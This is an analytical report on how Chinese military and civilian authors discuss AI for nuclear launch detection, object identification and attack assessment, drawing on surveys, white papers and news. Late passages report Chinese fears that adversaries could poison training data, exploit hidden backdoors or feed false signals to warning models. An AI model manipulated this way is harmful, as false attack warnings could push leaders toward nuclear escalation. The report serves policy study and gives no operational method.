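# Chinese military writing on AI for nuclear early warning and attack assessment

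## What must a nuclear warning system work out, and what does China have?

A nuclear early warning system is a network of satellites, radars, communication links and command posts that a state uses to detect a missile attack while the missiles are still in flight. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first ones during the Cold War. China has built most of its present system since 2009. Over the same period, authors connected with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, have published proposals to give parts of the work to machine learning, which is software that derives its rules from examples. The proposals concern detecting a launch, identifying whatever is flying and judging how serious an attack is, all of which any warning system must do.

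### From launch to order

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about half an hour to reach its target and burns its engines only for the first few minutes. During those minutes, a satellite in high orbit can detect its exhaust, which is bright in infrared against the cold Earth. Detection shows only that something hot has appeared at a certain place and time and is moving. Operators or software search a series of infrared images for a point whose brightness and motion match those of a rocket. Sunlight reflected off high clouds can also produce a bright point.

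Once the engines stop, the plume disappears and the missile coasts. Ground radars then do most of the tracking, sending out pulses and timing the echoes to measure an object's distance, direction and speed. Operators use these measurements to work out where the object came from and where it will land. Above the atmosphere only gravity acts on it, so six numbers, three for position and three for velocity, determine its whole path. But measurement errors grow along that path. An error of ten metres per second in the velocity becomes about ten kilometres at the impact point after a thousand seconds of flight. An early track can therefore show that a missile is heading for a field of silos well before it shows which silo. Cruise missiles and bombers are harder still, because they do not follow a predictable ballistic path and give off only a weak infrared signature, as Richter and Tom (2026)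 note in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, an analysis of Chinese writing on false alarms.

Identification means working out whether the tracked object is a rocket carrying a satellite, a test missile, a warhead, a decoy built to resemble a warhead, or a spent rocket stage. The useful data are the plume's brightness over time, the strength of the radar echo, its flicker as the object spins or tumbles, and how sharply air slows the object late in flight (a light decoy loses speed faster than a heavy warhead). Some facts can't be measured in any of these ways. Richter and Tom cite a Chinese expert who argued in the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, that nobody can really tell whether a Tomahawk cruise missile in flight is nuclear or conventional.

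Attack assessment uses all the tracks together to judge whether an attack is real, who launched it, how large it is, and what it will hit. One missile headed for open ocean and two hundred headed for silo fields call for very different assessments, even if each track is equally good. (Chinese technical papers also use the term "threat assessment", 威胁评估, more narrowly, for a computed score or ranking of how dangerous each tracked object is.) At this step, American practice adds a safeguard called dual phenomenology, which requires two sensors that work on different physical principles, normally infrared satellites and radar, to each confirm the attack. A fault or natural effect that causes a false reading in one will probably not cause the same false reading in the other at the same time.

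Leaders then decide whether to retaliate at once, wait, or not retaliate. In China, a very small group at the top of the Party makes that decision, and it would have only minutes to do so. If the group decides to launch, the command system must get the order to the missile crews, who must confirm that it is genuine and fire before the attack arrives. They cannot fire in time if the missiles need an hour of preparation.

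This sequence comes from the physics of missile flight and from foreign practice. *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* (Hayes, 2026) summarises a U.S. Strategic Command document that sets out the warning hierarchy and the procedures for avoiding and managing errors. China has disclosed far less. According to *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), its official releases have historically offered guiding principles more than operational detail, and most of what outsiders know about Chinese nuclear command comes from secondary sources. China has not made public how a command centre divides these steps between people, desks and computers.

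### Early warning counterstrike

The Chinese term for retaliating based on a warning is early warning counterstrike (预警反击). The U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), the Pentagon's yearly survey of China's armed forces, defines it as a posture in which warning of a missile strike enables China to launch a counterstrike before the enemy's first strike can detonate. The Pentagon considers it similar to the Western "launch on warning". American officials call the U.S. posture "launch under attack", and Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, calls it "launch on warning" only for simplicity.

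Launch on warning is in tension with China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. According to Defence24's *Launch on warning*, a trade-press summary of recent research, the Academy of Military Science's 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* allows a rapid counterstrike once China has established with certainty that an enemy has launched nuclear missiles. The book reportedly treats this as consistent with the pledge because the enemy has still struck first. By contrast, Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, called on all nuclear powers in 2019 to abandon launch on warning.

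For decades, China had little need for early warning. According to the abstract of a talk by the analyst Tong Zhao at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, it had around two hundred warheads and kept them apart from the missiles, so retaliation would have come hours or possibly days after an attack. A force that plans to absorb an attack and retaliate the next day gains almost nothing from twenty minutes' notice. It needs a few missiles to survive, and China sought to ensure this through secrecy and a small, survivable force. China did build warning radars early on, but mainly to help shoot missiles down. CSIS, a Washington think tank, traces them to the 640 Project, a missile defence programme that Mao Zedong ordered in 1964. A phased-array radar in Hebei began work in 1974 and a tracking radar in Yunnan in 1977.

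In 2021 researchers found three fields in northern and western China with hundreds of new missile silos, which, unlike truck-mounted missiles, cannot move. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* models an American strike on the silos with submarine-launched warheads and finds that no more than two or three ICBMs would survive, even if China had filled the new fields with armed missiles. The military case for launching on warning is that the missiles would leave their silos before the warheads arrived.

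Vulnerable silos cannot fully explain China's interest in early warning counterstrike, because the interest predates them. Defence24 dates an order to strengthen research on it to 2010, when the arsenal was small and a single disarming strike might have destroyed it, and argues that this reason mostly no longer applies to today's larger force. The CSIS model suggests that the need for warning remains, but it covers only silos, and China also has road-mobile missiles and submarines. Both can be right, because the force as a whole may be safer than it was even if the silos depend heavily on warning.

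### Satellites, radars and missiles on alert

The Pentagon judged in December 2025, in an assessment that mainly covers 2024, that China "probably made progress" towards early warning counterstrike and will keep refining it and training for it through the rest of the decade. In 2024 and early 2025 China probably added two TJS (also known as Huoyan-1) satellites, which likely carry infrared sensors, in geosynchronous orbit. Such satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once, probably corroborate those alerts. Defence24 reports a count of at least seven of these radars at six sites, with a range of about 4,000 km according to Chinese accounts. The Pentagon also judges that the PLA has likely loaded solid-fuel ICBMs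 into more than 100 silos, and that in December 2024 it fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, as a launch on warning would require.

Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, a study for the U.S. Defense Threat Reduction Agency, conclude that China has all three elements of a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture: sensors that can detect, characterise and track a strike, forces that can launch at short notice, and a command structure that can process the warning and send out orders quickly. This finding about capability does not establish how China would respond to a warning of attack. They add that the PLA does not appear to have shifted to the posture yet.

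The Chinese government itself says less. The State Council Information Office's November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, states that China is improving "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response". The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* reads this passage as addressing the American claim about launch on warning without confirming it. Even that reading may overstate the connection, since the 2015 defence white paper contained almost the same list. The passage shows that warning has been a stated priority of the nuclear force for a decade, but it gives no rule for when China would fire.

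Outside analysts disagree on how many satellites there are. Cheng, citing a 2023 article, names three (TJS-2, TJS-5 and TJS-6). *Is the Hunt Back On?* also gives three, while Defence24 reports estimates of three to five. If the Pentagon's two additions are separate from the older three and all still work, the total is five.

Even five satellites are few. Defence24 warns that with three, losing one could leave the whole system blind, and Chinese analysts argue that they need more sensors to confirm an attack with confidence. Part of the problem is that China has stationed its satellites over the Indian Ocean, the South China Sea and the Pacific, and from geosynchronous orbit only the Pacific position has a line of sight to the American missile fields in Montana and North Dakota. The radars cannot make up for a missing satellite early in a missile's flight, because a missile from those fields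 comes within 4,000 km of them only late in its flight.

The readiness of the missiles is also in doubt. A loaded silo may hold a missile without a warhead. Cheng cites a 2024 estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that China had mated about 24 warheads to their missiles. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the total stockpile at roughly 600. Cheng also considers it uncertain what share of the silos China will keep on high alert. The Pentagon lists malfunctioning silo lids among the results of corruption in China's military procurement. Even so, *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026) reports from satellite images that an extensive set of additional military sites is under construction around the silo fields.

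### The vocabulary of automation

Chinese proposals for automating the chain use a few technical terms. A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories. For a warning system, it might take measurements of an object (speed, echo strength, rate of flicker, temperature) and return a score for each possible label, say 0.85 for warhead, 0.10 for decoy and 0.05 for debris. Someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold means the system misses fewer real attacks but produces more false alarms, which are reports of an attack that is not happening. Raising it has the opposite effect. Better measurements or a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error.

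Many recent classifiers are neural networks. The basic unit of such a network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and f is the function. A network stacks many of these units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Developers give the network training data, which are examples with known answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights little by little to shrink the gap between the network's output and the right answer. The network's reliability therefore depends heavily on how closely the examples resemble the inputs it will receive in use. No country has recordings of a large nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train warning networks on test flights, space launches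 and simulations. A network can also return a high score for an input quite unlike anything in its training data.

Data fusion means combining readings from several sensors into one estimate or verdict. In a simple case, a satellite and a radar both estimate an object's position, and software averages the two, giving more weight to the more accurate one. Fusion can also combine labels assigned by separate classifiers. Fusion differs from corroboration, in which an officer sees the satellite and radar results side by side and asks whether they agree. Richter and Tom find that Chinese researchers prioritise fusion, often with machine learning, to recognise ballistic missiles faster and more accurately.

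The PLA calls forces "informatized" (信息化) when networks link their sensors, command posts and weapons so that data quickly reach whoever needs them. It calls the next stage "intelligentized" (智能化), in which forces are built around artificial intelligence that also helps interpret the data. In an informatized warning centre, radar tracks from distant stations appear on one screen and officers work out what they mean. In an intelligentized centre, software would label and rank the tracks before the officers saw them. Saalman expects that AI would help the Rocket Force, the PLA service that operates China's land-based missiles, to sift large volumes of warning data and pass on the results in time. She is inferring what AI could contribute as the system develops, and does not identify a Chinese warning centre that already works this way.

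## Who writes about this in China, and do the texts describe systems in use?

China officially discloses so little that outsiders rely heavily on what Chinese authors publish about AI in early warning. These authors range from researchers at the PLA's senior academy to professors of international relations with no known access to the nuclear force, so a claim about AI and early warning can be settled teaching or a guess, depending on who wrote it.

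The PLA publishes more than one might expect. Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist whose book on Chinese deterrence draws on more than 200 interviews, gives two reasons in ChinaTalk's *Under the Nuclear Shadow*. First, an army has to teach its own officers, and at least ten years ago anyone could find in certain Chinese bookshops what the PLA was teaching about almost every aspect of warfare. Second, an army has to reveal something about its weapons and plans if it wants other countries to believe its threats. But she accepts that open sources will never reveal war plans, exact weapon specifications or the precise details of some PLA organisations.

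China has a reason to advertise early warning counterstrike, since an enemy who expects retaliation within minutes may decide not to attack. It has much less reason to publish the software that would label a missile track, because that software is closer to a weapon specification. Open texts are therefore likely to be better evidence that the PLA wants faster warning than evidence of how its systems produce it.

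### Textbooks, newspapers and laboratories

Textbooks carry the most institutional weight, and the best known is *Science of Military Strategy*. The Academy of Military Science produced the 2013 edition, which allows a rapid counterstrike, and the PLA's National Defense University produced the 2020 edition. Officers study these books, so they are good evidence of which ideas the PLA accepts. Saalman finds that the 2020 edition covers nuclear posture and deterrence strategy but gives few concrete details about nuclear command, control and communications. It probably doesn't explain whether software or an officer decides that two radar tracks belong to the same missile. The only nuclear passage that Saalman reports from the government's 2017 national AI development plan is a brief reference to security at nuclear power operations.

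Commentary in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, is far more plentiful. In about 370 military theory articles it ran in 2023, writers expected AI to change warfare mainly in four areas: situational awareness, decision-making, unmanned weapons, and "cognitive domain" operations, which try to shape what an enemy thinks. The first two overlap with the work of a warning centre, but the writers discussed them as general military problems. Some also wrote about bad data, malfunction, loss of human control and unintended escalation.

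*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, found that between January 2024 and July 2025 the newspaper printed one or two articles a month on using AI to strengthen "kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. Contributors included officers of an air defence brigade as well as academy researchers. One of the most enthusiastic was Major General Zeng Haiqing, who wrote that intelligent combat systems could make "instant kills" possible. Zeng's rank shows that the idea is respectable in the PLA, but he serves in the Henan Provincial Military District, and such districts mainly handle conscription, militia and mobilisation, so his article is not evidence of how the nuclear force works. Wang and colleagues also warn that news and opinion pieces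 tend to follow the Party's line and may leave out weaknesses that the Party would find awkward.

The Academy of Military Science does research for the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party body that commands the PLA and is chaired by Xi Jinping. Because the academy helps write doctrine, a paper by one of its researchers may reflect what senior officers are discussing. It may also be one person's reading of foreign reports.

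Papers from the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which trains engineers and officers, are more often about methods, such as keeping a group of drones in formation or passing data between them. A good methods paper shows that a team has made something work, at least on a computer, but it rarely shows whether a military unit asked for the result or adopted it.

The Air Force Early Warning Academy in Wuhan and the Korla complex in Xinjiang work more closely with the sensors. The academy trains officers for radar and warning work, and Korla tests missile defences and has a large phased-array radar. An author at either place may have worked with measurements from real missile flights, which would make a paper on recognising warheads more credible than the same paper from a civilian university. But most of those measurements would come from China's own test missiles, and an author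 with access to the best data would also have the strongest reasons not to publish it.

State defence companies, which build the equipment, also publish on military AI. Saalman finds that the institutions whose researchers write about it include China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a large maker of military radars. These researchers often write with colleagues at other institutions. Engineers at such a company know what the next radar could do, but they also have an interest in convincing the PLA that it needs one, so a paper about a future "intelligent" radar can be a sales pitch as well as research.

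Civilian scholars say more about nuclear danger. As early as 2018, two authors at Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy discussed how AI could steady relations between nuclear powers and how it could threaten their ability to retaliate. Such scholars sometimes advise the government and meet foreign experts, so their work is a useful guide to the ideas being discussed. It is weak evidence about equipment because few of them can inspect it.

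### What the large surveys found

Several groups have tried to avoid relying on a single striking quotation by reading large numbers of Chinese texts. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 academic journals and PLA news media. They chose the journals by "snowballing", starting with a few and adding others in which they found PLA-affiliated authors had published. The list includes *Modern Defense Technology*, *Tactical Missile Technology* and the journals of NUDT and the Air Force Engineering University. For some articles, they could get only an abstract or a summary. They could not reliably tell which papers mattered most, because the papers were too recent to have been cited much.

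They found a broad programme of research on kill chains. Chinese authors had written about detecting small targets, recognising radar jamming, identifying flight patterns, tracking objects with neural networks, predicting an opponent's intent and merging information from land, sea, air and space. Each of these tasks has a counterpart in missile warning, but the papers are mostly about drones, ships, aircraft and battlefield command.

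The RAND study was not about nuclear warning, and its list of journals includes none published by the Early Warning Academy. Its sample could therefore have missed many papers on infrared launch detection written in those 19 months. The survey provides considerable evidence of the PLA's general interest in AI, but very little evidence either way about AI in the nuclear warning system.

A *New York Times* review published on 23 November 2026 deals more directly with nuclear weapons. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chris Buckley, the newspaper's chief China correspondent, read more than 100 recent studies by Chinese military and civilian researchers and spoke to experts and former American officials. The researchers' main worry was that AI would help American forces find, track and destroy Chinese missiles before China could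 use them.

The review also covers China's own plans for AI, but the examples other news outlets reported are about getting missiles through enemy defences. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) describes studies of how AI could help the Rocket Force's ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons evade interception. This use of AI comes after the decision to launch, whereas warning comes before it. La Nouvelle Tribune adds that the review reports fears and forward-looking analysis, and contains no official statement from Beijing.

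The surveys disagree on how much PLA authors worry about escalation. The *PLA Daily* articles of 2023 include it among the risks, while Wang and colleagues found relatively little PLA research on escalation or on AI escaping human control in 2024 and the first half of 2025. The difference may partly reflect which texts each survey counted, since a newspaper columnist can mention escalation in a paragraph, while an engineer writing about radar jamming has no need to. Wang and colleagues suggest other explanations, including a lack of interest, a habit of leaving the subject to civilian experts, and a rule that confines it to classified or internal journals. The last possibility is the most troublesome for researchers studying nuclear warning, because outsiders might never see the most serious discussions of escalation.

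PLA researchers still pay some attention to error. Two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*.

### Simulations, missile defence and American systems

Even a text that is plainly about missiles and AI can mislead, often because its missile data are simulated. Wang and colleagues report that PLA authors complain of too little real-world data and propose to make up the shortage with computer-generated, or synthetic, data. For example, an engineer who wants a program to tell warheads from decoys, but has no recordings of enemy missiles, might write a simulator that produces 10,000 flights, half of them warheads and half decoys. The engineer makes the decoys tumble slightly faster, adds random noise, and trains a neural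 network on 8,000 of the flights. The network might then label 97 per cent of the other 2,000 simulated flights correctly.

That score (the numbers are invented, but the procedure is standard) shows that the network has found the difference in tumbling that the engineer put into the simulation. It does not measure how well the network would do against a country that built decoys to tumble exactly as its warheads do. The result still has some value, because a method that fails in simulation will almost certainly fail in service. A method that succeeds must still pass many more tests, with real sensors and people trying to fool them.

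Missile defence also causes confusion, because it uses "threat assessment" in a narrow technical sense. A commander with twenty interceptors and forty incoming objects needs a threat assessment to know which objects to shoot at first. Wang and colleagues describe a 2022 paper by four researchers at the Air Force Engineering University on predicting the intent of unmanned aircraft. Its threat assessment separates attack drones from reconnaissance drones and decoys, so that defenders don't waste weapons on unimportant targets. A search of Chinese databases for "threat assessment" would return a great many papers of this kind, few of them about judging a nuclear attack.

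A radar track accurate enough to guide an interceptor is also accurate enough to show where a missile came from and roughly where it will land. Work on interception could therefore improve warning for retaliation, even if that was not its purpose. But an interceptor crew can assume that an attack is under way, while a nuclear warning centre has to establish whether there is one. A program may rank targets very well and still be unfit for determining whether an attack is happening, which is the question that matters most to a national leader. A false report of an attack could bring about a nuclear war, whereas a crew that misjudges a decoy loses an interceptor.

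Much Chinese policy writing is about the United States. Yuan (2026) reports in a policy brief, *China and AI-Military Integration*, that Chinese analysts closely follow how other nuclear powers use AI in early warning, reconnaissance, command systems and missile launchers. Yuan cites a 2025 article by Yang Nan in *Contemporary International Relations* that assesses the American AI arms posture and its strategic effects. Saalman shows that American systems also feature prominently in technical papers. The Taiwanese news site United Daily News (聯合新聞網) reports in *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？* that the Rocket Force is watching U.S. Strategic Command in particular, because the command has said it wants AI to improve its decision-making.

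This makes it easy to mistake a description of American plans for a Chinese proposal. In the line from the *New York Times* review that other outlets repeated most, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that AI and other technologies could cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. They were describing what the United States might do, and United Daily News calls it a hypothetical scenario.

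Chinese writing about American forces is still evidence about China, because it shows which dangers Chinese researchers take seriously. Saalman argues that it also influences what Chinese scientists develop, whether they want to copy an American capability or counter it. Some of the fears are older than the current interest in AI. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, cites a 2018 article in which Zhang Yan of China's National Defense University stressed that conventional precision weapons could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. A researcher who believes this has an obvious reason to want better warning, but an outside reader who links that motive to a particular Chinese program is making an inference.

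English-language summaries also need checking. Yuan's brief usefully lists many Chinese journals and authors, but the footnote for its claim that American military AI would undermine stability in a crisis reads only "Chinese sources here", apparently a placeholder that was never replaced.

### What is in service

The clearest public evidence of the PLA using AI is in areas far from nuclear warning. Wang and colleagues found reports that units in several regions of China use it to manage supplies, and many articles on its use in education and simulated training. They found only conceptual discussion of AI that speeds up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting in combat, with no concrete application or published result. Missile warning would belong near the start of that cycle.

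In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that NUDT researchers were testing their methods for controlling drone swarms on actual aircraft, and that one operator could direct more than 200 drones. Such tests go beyond simulation but fall well short of fielding the swarm in a combat unit. Official publicity can also make "intelligentized" sound grander than it is. Before the military parade of September 2025, *People's Daily* highlighted three signs of the forces' high level of intelligence: unmanned combat systems, the use of simulation to rehearse the parade, and the use of AI to register and monitor the equipment.

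Saalman's February 2026 inventory for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) makes the most direct claim about warning. Its summary states that China has integrated AI for "decision making and situational awareness" into radars, early warning platforms and two types of bomber. If so, Chinese equipment already includes some of the automation that Chinese authors propose.

Saalman bases the claim on official documents and on technical, media and industry reports. These are reasonable sources for an inventory, but manufacturers may describe ordinary signal processing as AI, and journalists may repeat the description. Her introduction is also more cautious than her summary, referring to systems that "are thought to incorporate AI".

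The category is also broad. An "early warning platform" can be a satellite that detects missile launches or an aircraft that detects other aircraft. AI in a radar might filter out echoes from birds and weather, or it might label a track as a warhead. The inventory makes it plausible that AI helps with some of the work inside Chinese radars, but it doesn't establish that any program combines satellite and radar reports to judge whether China is under nuclear attack.

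Procurement documents are in some ways better evidence than journals, since they show what the PLA is ready to pay for. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and, separately, 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same years. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the requests cover unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking, and finding targets on land, at sea and in space. The PLA also wants software that supports commanders' decisions by anticipating an enemy's moves, but the article does not list missile warning among the requests.

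A request for proposals usually describes something the buyer does not yet have, so it is evidence of demand. An award notice is stronger evidence because it shows that a supplier has agreed to deliver. The PLA is also unlikely to advertise the most sensitive parts of its nuclear warning system in a public tender. Missile warning may therefore be missing from the list either because the PLA has no such project or because the project is secret.

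China's top leadership is clearly interested in military AI. Xi Jinping brought senior officials together in July 2026 to discuss its uses, according to La Nouvelle Tribune and Clubic. Attention from Xi, who chairs the CMC, can quickly bring money and talented people into a field, and it gives officers a reason to present their projects as AI. Neither report connects the meeting with early warning or mentions a decision to put a system into service.

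Chinese writers give reasons to doubt that the PLA has made much progress with military AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) examined 59 Chinese journal articles published between 2020 and 2022 by PLA officers and researchers, defence-industry engineers and academics. These writers saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, but many worried that the PLA remained behind in developing and fielding it.

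In the later articles in the RAND survey, PLA authors say that real-world data are scarce and poorly integrated, and that links between sensors, services and unmanned systems need to improve. They also say that officers need training in how to question a program's output. The PLA already worries about the "five incapables", its term for a list of failings among commanders that includes being unable to evaluate a situation independently. Some authors fear that an enemy could feed false signals to the software, exploit a hidden backdoor in it, or attack the computing centres and power plants it depends on.

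China is also short of advanced chips. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security told the *New York Times* that the American lead in these chips adds to Beijing's worry, and Stanciuc cites a U.S. commission's November 2026 report that China's military was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips. The shortage probably matters less for warning than for many other uses of AI, because a network that sorts radar tracks can be thousands of times smaller than a large language model and can run on fairly ordinary hardware. The lack of data is harder to overcome than the lack of chips, which China can buy or smuggle, because it has no way to obtain recordings of a real attack.

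## Why do Chinese authors want AI in strategic warning, and what do they fear from it?

The Chinese case for AI in nuclear warning starts with the amount of data. Watching for an attack is laborious, and in a crisis reports about an adversary's movements can arrive faster than commanders can absorb them. A 2021 article in the Chinese periodical *Journal of Intelligence* proposes AI as the solution, according to *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, the Jamestown Foundation's 2025 China Brief survey of Chinese writing on the subject. Software would screen the incoming data, improve its quality and separate real warnings from false ones, giving leaders more time to respond.

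Filtering out stray echoes or removing noise from a faint track is much easier than telling a real warning from a false one, which requires judging whether an attack is under way.

AI can give leaders more time only by sorting warning data faster, since it doesn't change how long a missile takes to arrive. For example, if a staff needs eight minutes to assess an attack and a program needs two (the figures are invented), leaders gain six minutes to think. They lose most of that time if they ask the staff to check the program's work by hand.

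Other authors hope AI will do more than sort. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) translates dozens of passages from Chinese experts, some of them at PLA institutes. In one passage, AI would compare intelligence from different sources to recognise a nuclear attack faster and more accurately, and predict where an enemy may deploy its weapons. In another, it would also help protect command networks against cyberattack and jamming, and track an opponent's production and deployment of nuclear weapons, which could give warning long before a launch.

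According to one passage on command systems in general, machine intelligence can free commanders from habits of thought based on limited experience, and can draw knowledge from a few events or even a single one. The claim about single events is hard to believe for AI that learns from examples, because it performs worst when it has the fewest examples. China Brief also reports that some scholars foresee AI giving commanders options for responding to nuclear and non-nuclear threats, which would extend its role from warning to the decision on how to respond.

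Better information might also calm a crisis. The two Tsinghua authors who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2018 raised this possibility, and Su and Yuan find it in later work too. A state that can see what is happening is harder to surprise, and it can risk waiting if it sees that nobody has launched anything. But the same reconnaissance may also reveal where the other country keeps its missiles. Su and Yuan find Chinese opinion divided on whether AI would make nuclear relations more stable or less.

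Little of this amounts to a plan for China's own warning system. Two PLA analysts took their list of nuclear uses for AI from a 2019 English-language article by James Johnson. Su and Yuan note that Chinese discussion of AI in nuclear command still focuses on China's competitors.

### The fear of American AI

Another motive is rivalry with the United States. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the *New York Times* that China fears American forces could use AI to strike as soon as any weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move, United Daily News (聯合新聞網) reports. Such strikes would threaten China's road-mobile missiles, which are safe only as long as an enemy can't keep track of them.

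Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told the newspaper that such risks weigh heavily in China's strategic thinking. He said Beijing has to assess whether, in an extreme case, the United States might rely on AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken China's retaliation. The combination worries Chinese planners more than any one part would, because missile defence is much more likely to stop the few missiles that survive a strike than the whole force. China's arsenal is also much smaller than the American one, which has about 1,800 deployed warheads and more in reserve.

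Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*, an Emirati account of the *New York Times* review, presents this fear as a dilemma in which China must either launch on warning or risk losing its entire arsenal. Neither United Daily News nor La Nouvelle Tribune mentions this dilemma in its account of the same review, so Al Bayan may have added it. China Brief more cautiously offers its own inference that the closer China comes to a launch-on-warning posture, the more reason it has to use AI to process warning data.

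Chinese authors have proposed other responses. China Brief cites a March 2025 publication from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank, for the view that American use of AI in nuclear command will lead China to make its nuclear forces more mobile and better at getting through defences. Both measures would help missiles survive or reach their targets without requiring faster decisions.

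Quick warning would also address only part of the threat. If American forces used AI to find a mobile launcher and destroyed it with a drone or a low-flying cruise missile, China's warning satellites and large radars might detect very little. According to China Brief, a *PLA Daily* opinion article of July 2021 described a scenario in which swarms of drones slip through air defences to attack launchers, command networks and the early warning system itself. Fear of American AI therefore better explains China's interest in hard-to-find forces than its interest in faster missile warning.

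### The argument that little has changed

Some Chinese scholars think this fear is exaggerated. Jia and Wang (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The effect of AI technology on the form of war and its strategic significance"), argue that AI will change conventional war a great deal and nuclear deterrence very little. They call AI an "enabler" that improves an army's existing sensors and weapons but cannot free them from the limits of physics. When they wrote the paper, Jia Zifang taught at China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong at Peking University.

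Jia and Wang follow an attack from search to interception. Software can help find a missile only if a sensor first receives a signal from it. They give the example of a hypersonic weapon that flies low, reflects little radar energy and gives off little heat. If American radars and infrared satellites could not detect it, better algorithms would make no difference.

An attacker that finds a weapon must still destroy it. Drones with conventional explosives cannot break a hardened silo. They would also struggle to reach mobile launchers hidden in mountain caves deep inside a large country, and a limited number of underwater drones could not search whole oceans for submarines. Missiles that survived would still get through, because warheads travel too fast for drones to intercept them after the missiles' engines burn out. AI might help existing defences recognise targets, but it would not make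 interceptors much cheaper or more reliable.

Jia and Wang conclude that each major nuclear power will keep its ability to retaliate, so none will have a reason to strike first. They add in a footnote that a state that can rely on its ability to retaliate does not need to be able to launch on warning, so it avoids further shortening the time it has to decide.

Jia and Wang's argument is weakest where they assume that China can reliably retaliate. They wrote a year before researchers found the new silo fields, and their point about drones and silos does not apply to American nuclear warheads, which can destroy silos. China's later investment in early warning suggests that its leaders either doubted its forces would survive or wanted warning as well as survivable forces. Jia and Wang may still be right that AI adds little to the danger, since a fixed silo is easy to find without it.

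Their point about sensors also applies to what AI could do for China's own warning system, because no algorithm can let a satellite over the Indian Ocean see Montana. Jia and Wang also do not think AI suits strategic decisions. They say it works best on tasks with clear boundaries, clear rules and easily quantified values, such as board games and image recognition. They accept that it could help leaders work through more intelligence and correct false impressions, but they do not think disputes between great powers can always be turned into a game with fixed rules.

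This position may have fewer supporters than the surveys suggest. Su and Yuan quote three passages that play down AI's nuclear effects. Two are word for word from Jia and Wang's article, and the third closely follows its reasoning and much of its wording. China Brief cites sceptics from a 2020 journal who make the same points about silos, caves and oceans, so they are probably Jia and Wang again.

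### What the critics fear

Other Chinese authors think that AI could do real harm inside a nuclear warning system. Their most basic complaint is the shortage of training data, which PLA authors in the RAND survey also raised. One Chinese observer cited in China Brief considers the shortage especially serious in the nuclear field. An author in Su and Yuan's collection adds that data for military command systems often lacks labels showing which judgement was correct. The same author considers AI far worse than people at telling real situations from fake ones when information is incomplete, and says that nobody has yet tested threat-assessment algorithms on data from actual combat.

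One proposed remedy for the shortage of training data is to collect it from online war games, with help from civilian companies and players. These games could produce a lot of data about how people behave in an imagined war, but much less about how a warhead appears on a particular radar.

An enemy could also corrupt the data. According to China Brief, the *PLA Daily* article of July 2021 warned that an adversary who understood how a model weighs information could lead it to a false conclusion by revealing some facts and hiding others. An author whom Su and Yuan translate worries that an opponent or a third party might contaminate the training data. Operators might then trust a system that had been wrong from the start, and the author adds that its warnings are often hard to verify in the real world.

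False messages could mislead people as well as machines. In 2021, analysts at the National University of Defense Technology wrote about deepfakes (convincing false recordings made with AI) of senior civilian or military leaders. If such a recording reached another country's intelligence service, that country could misjudge the leaders' intentions. The recording could also make a doubtful radar warning easier to believe.

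The same analysts feared that AI could help attackers paralyse nuclear weapons systems so fast that a state would feel pressure to use its weapons. They thought the danger greatest for a state that launches on warning, because it would have little time to find out who was responsible. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts similarly warned that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave Washington or Beijing minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

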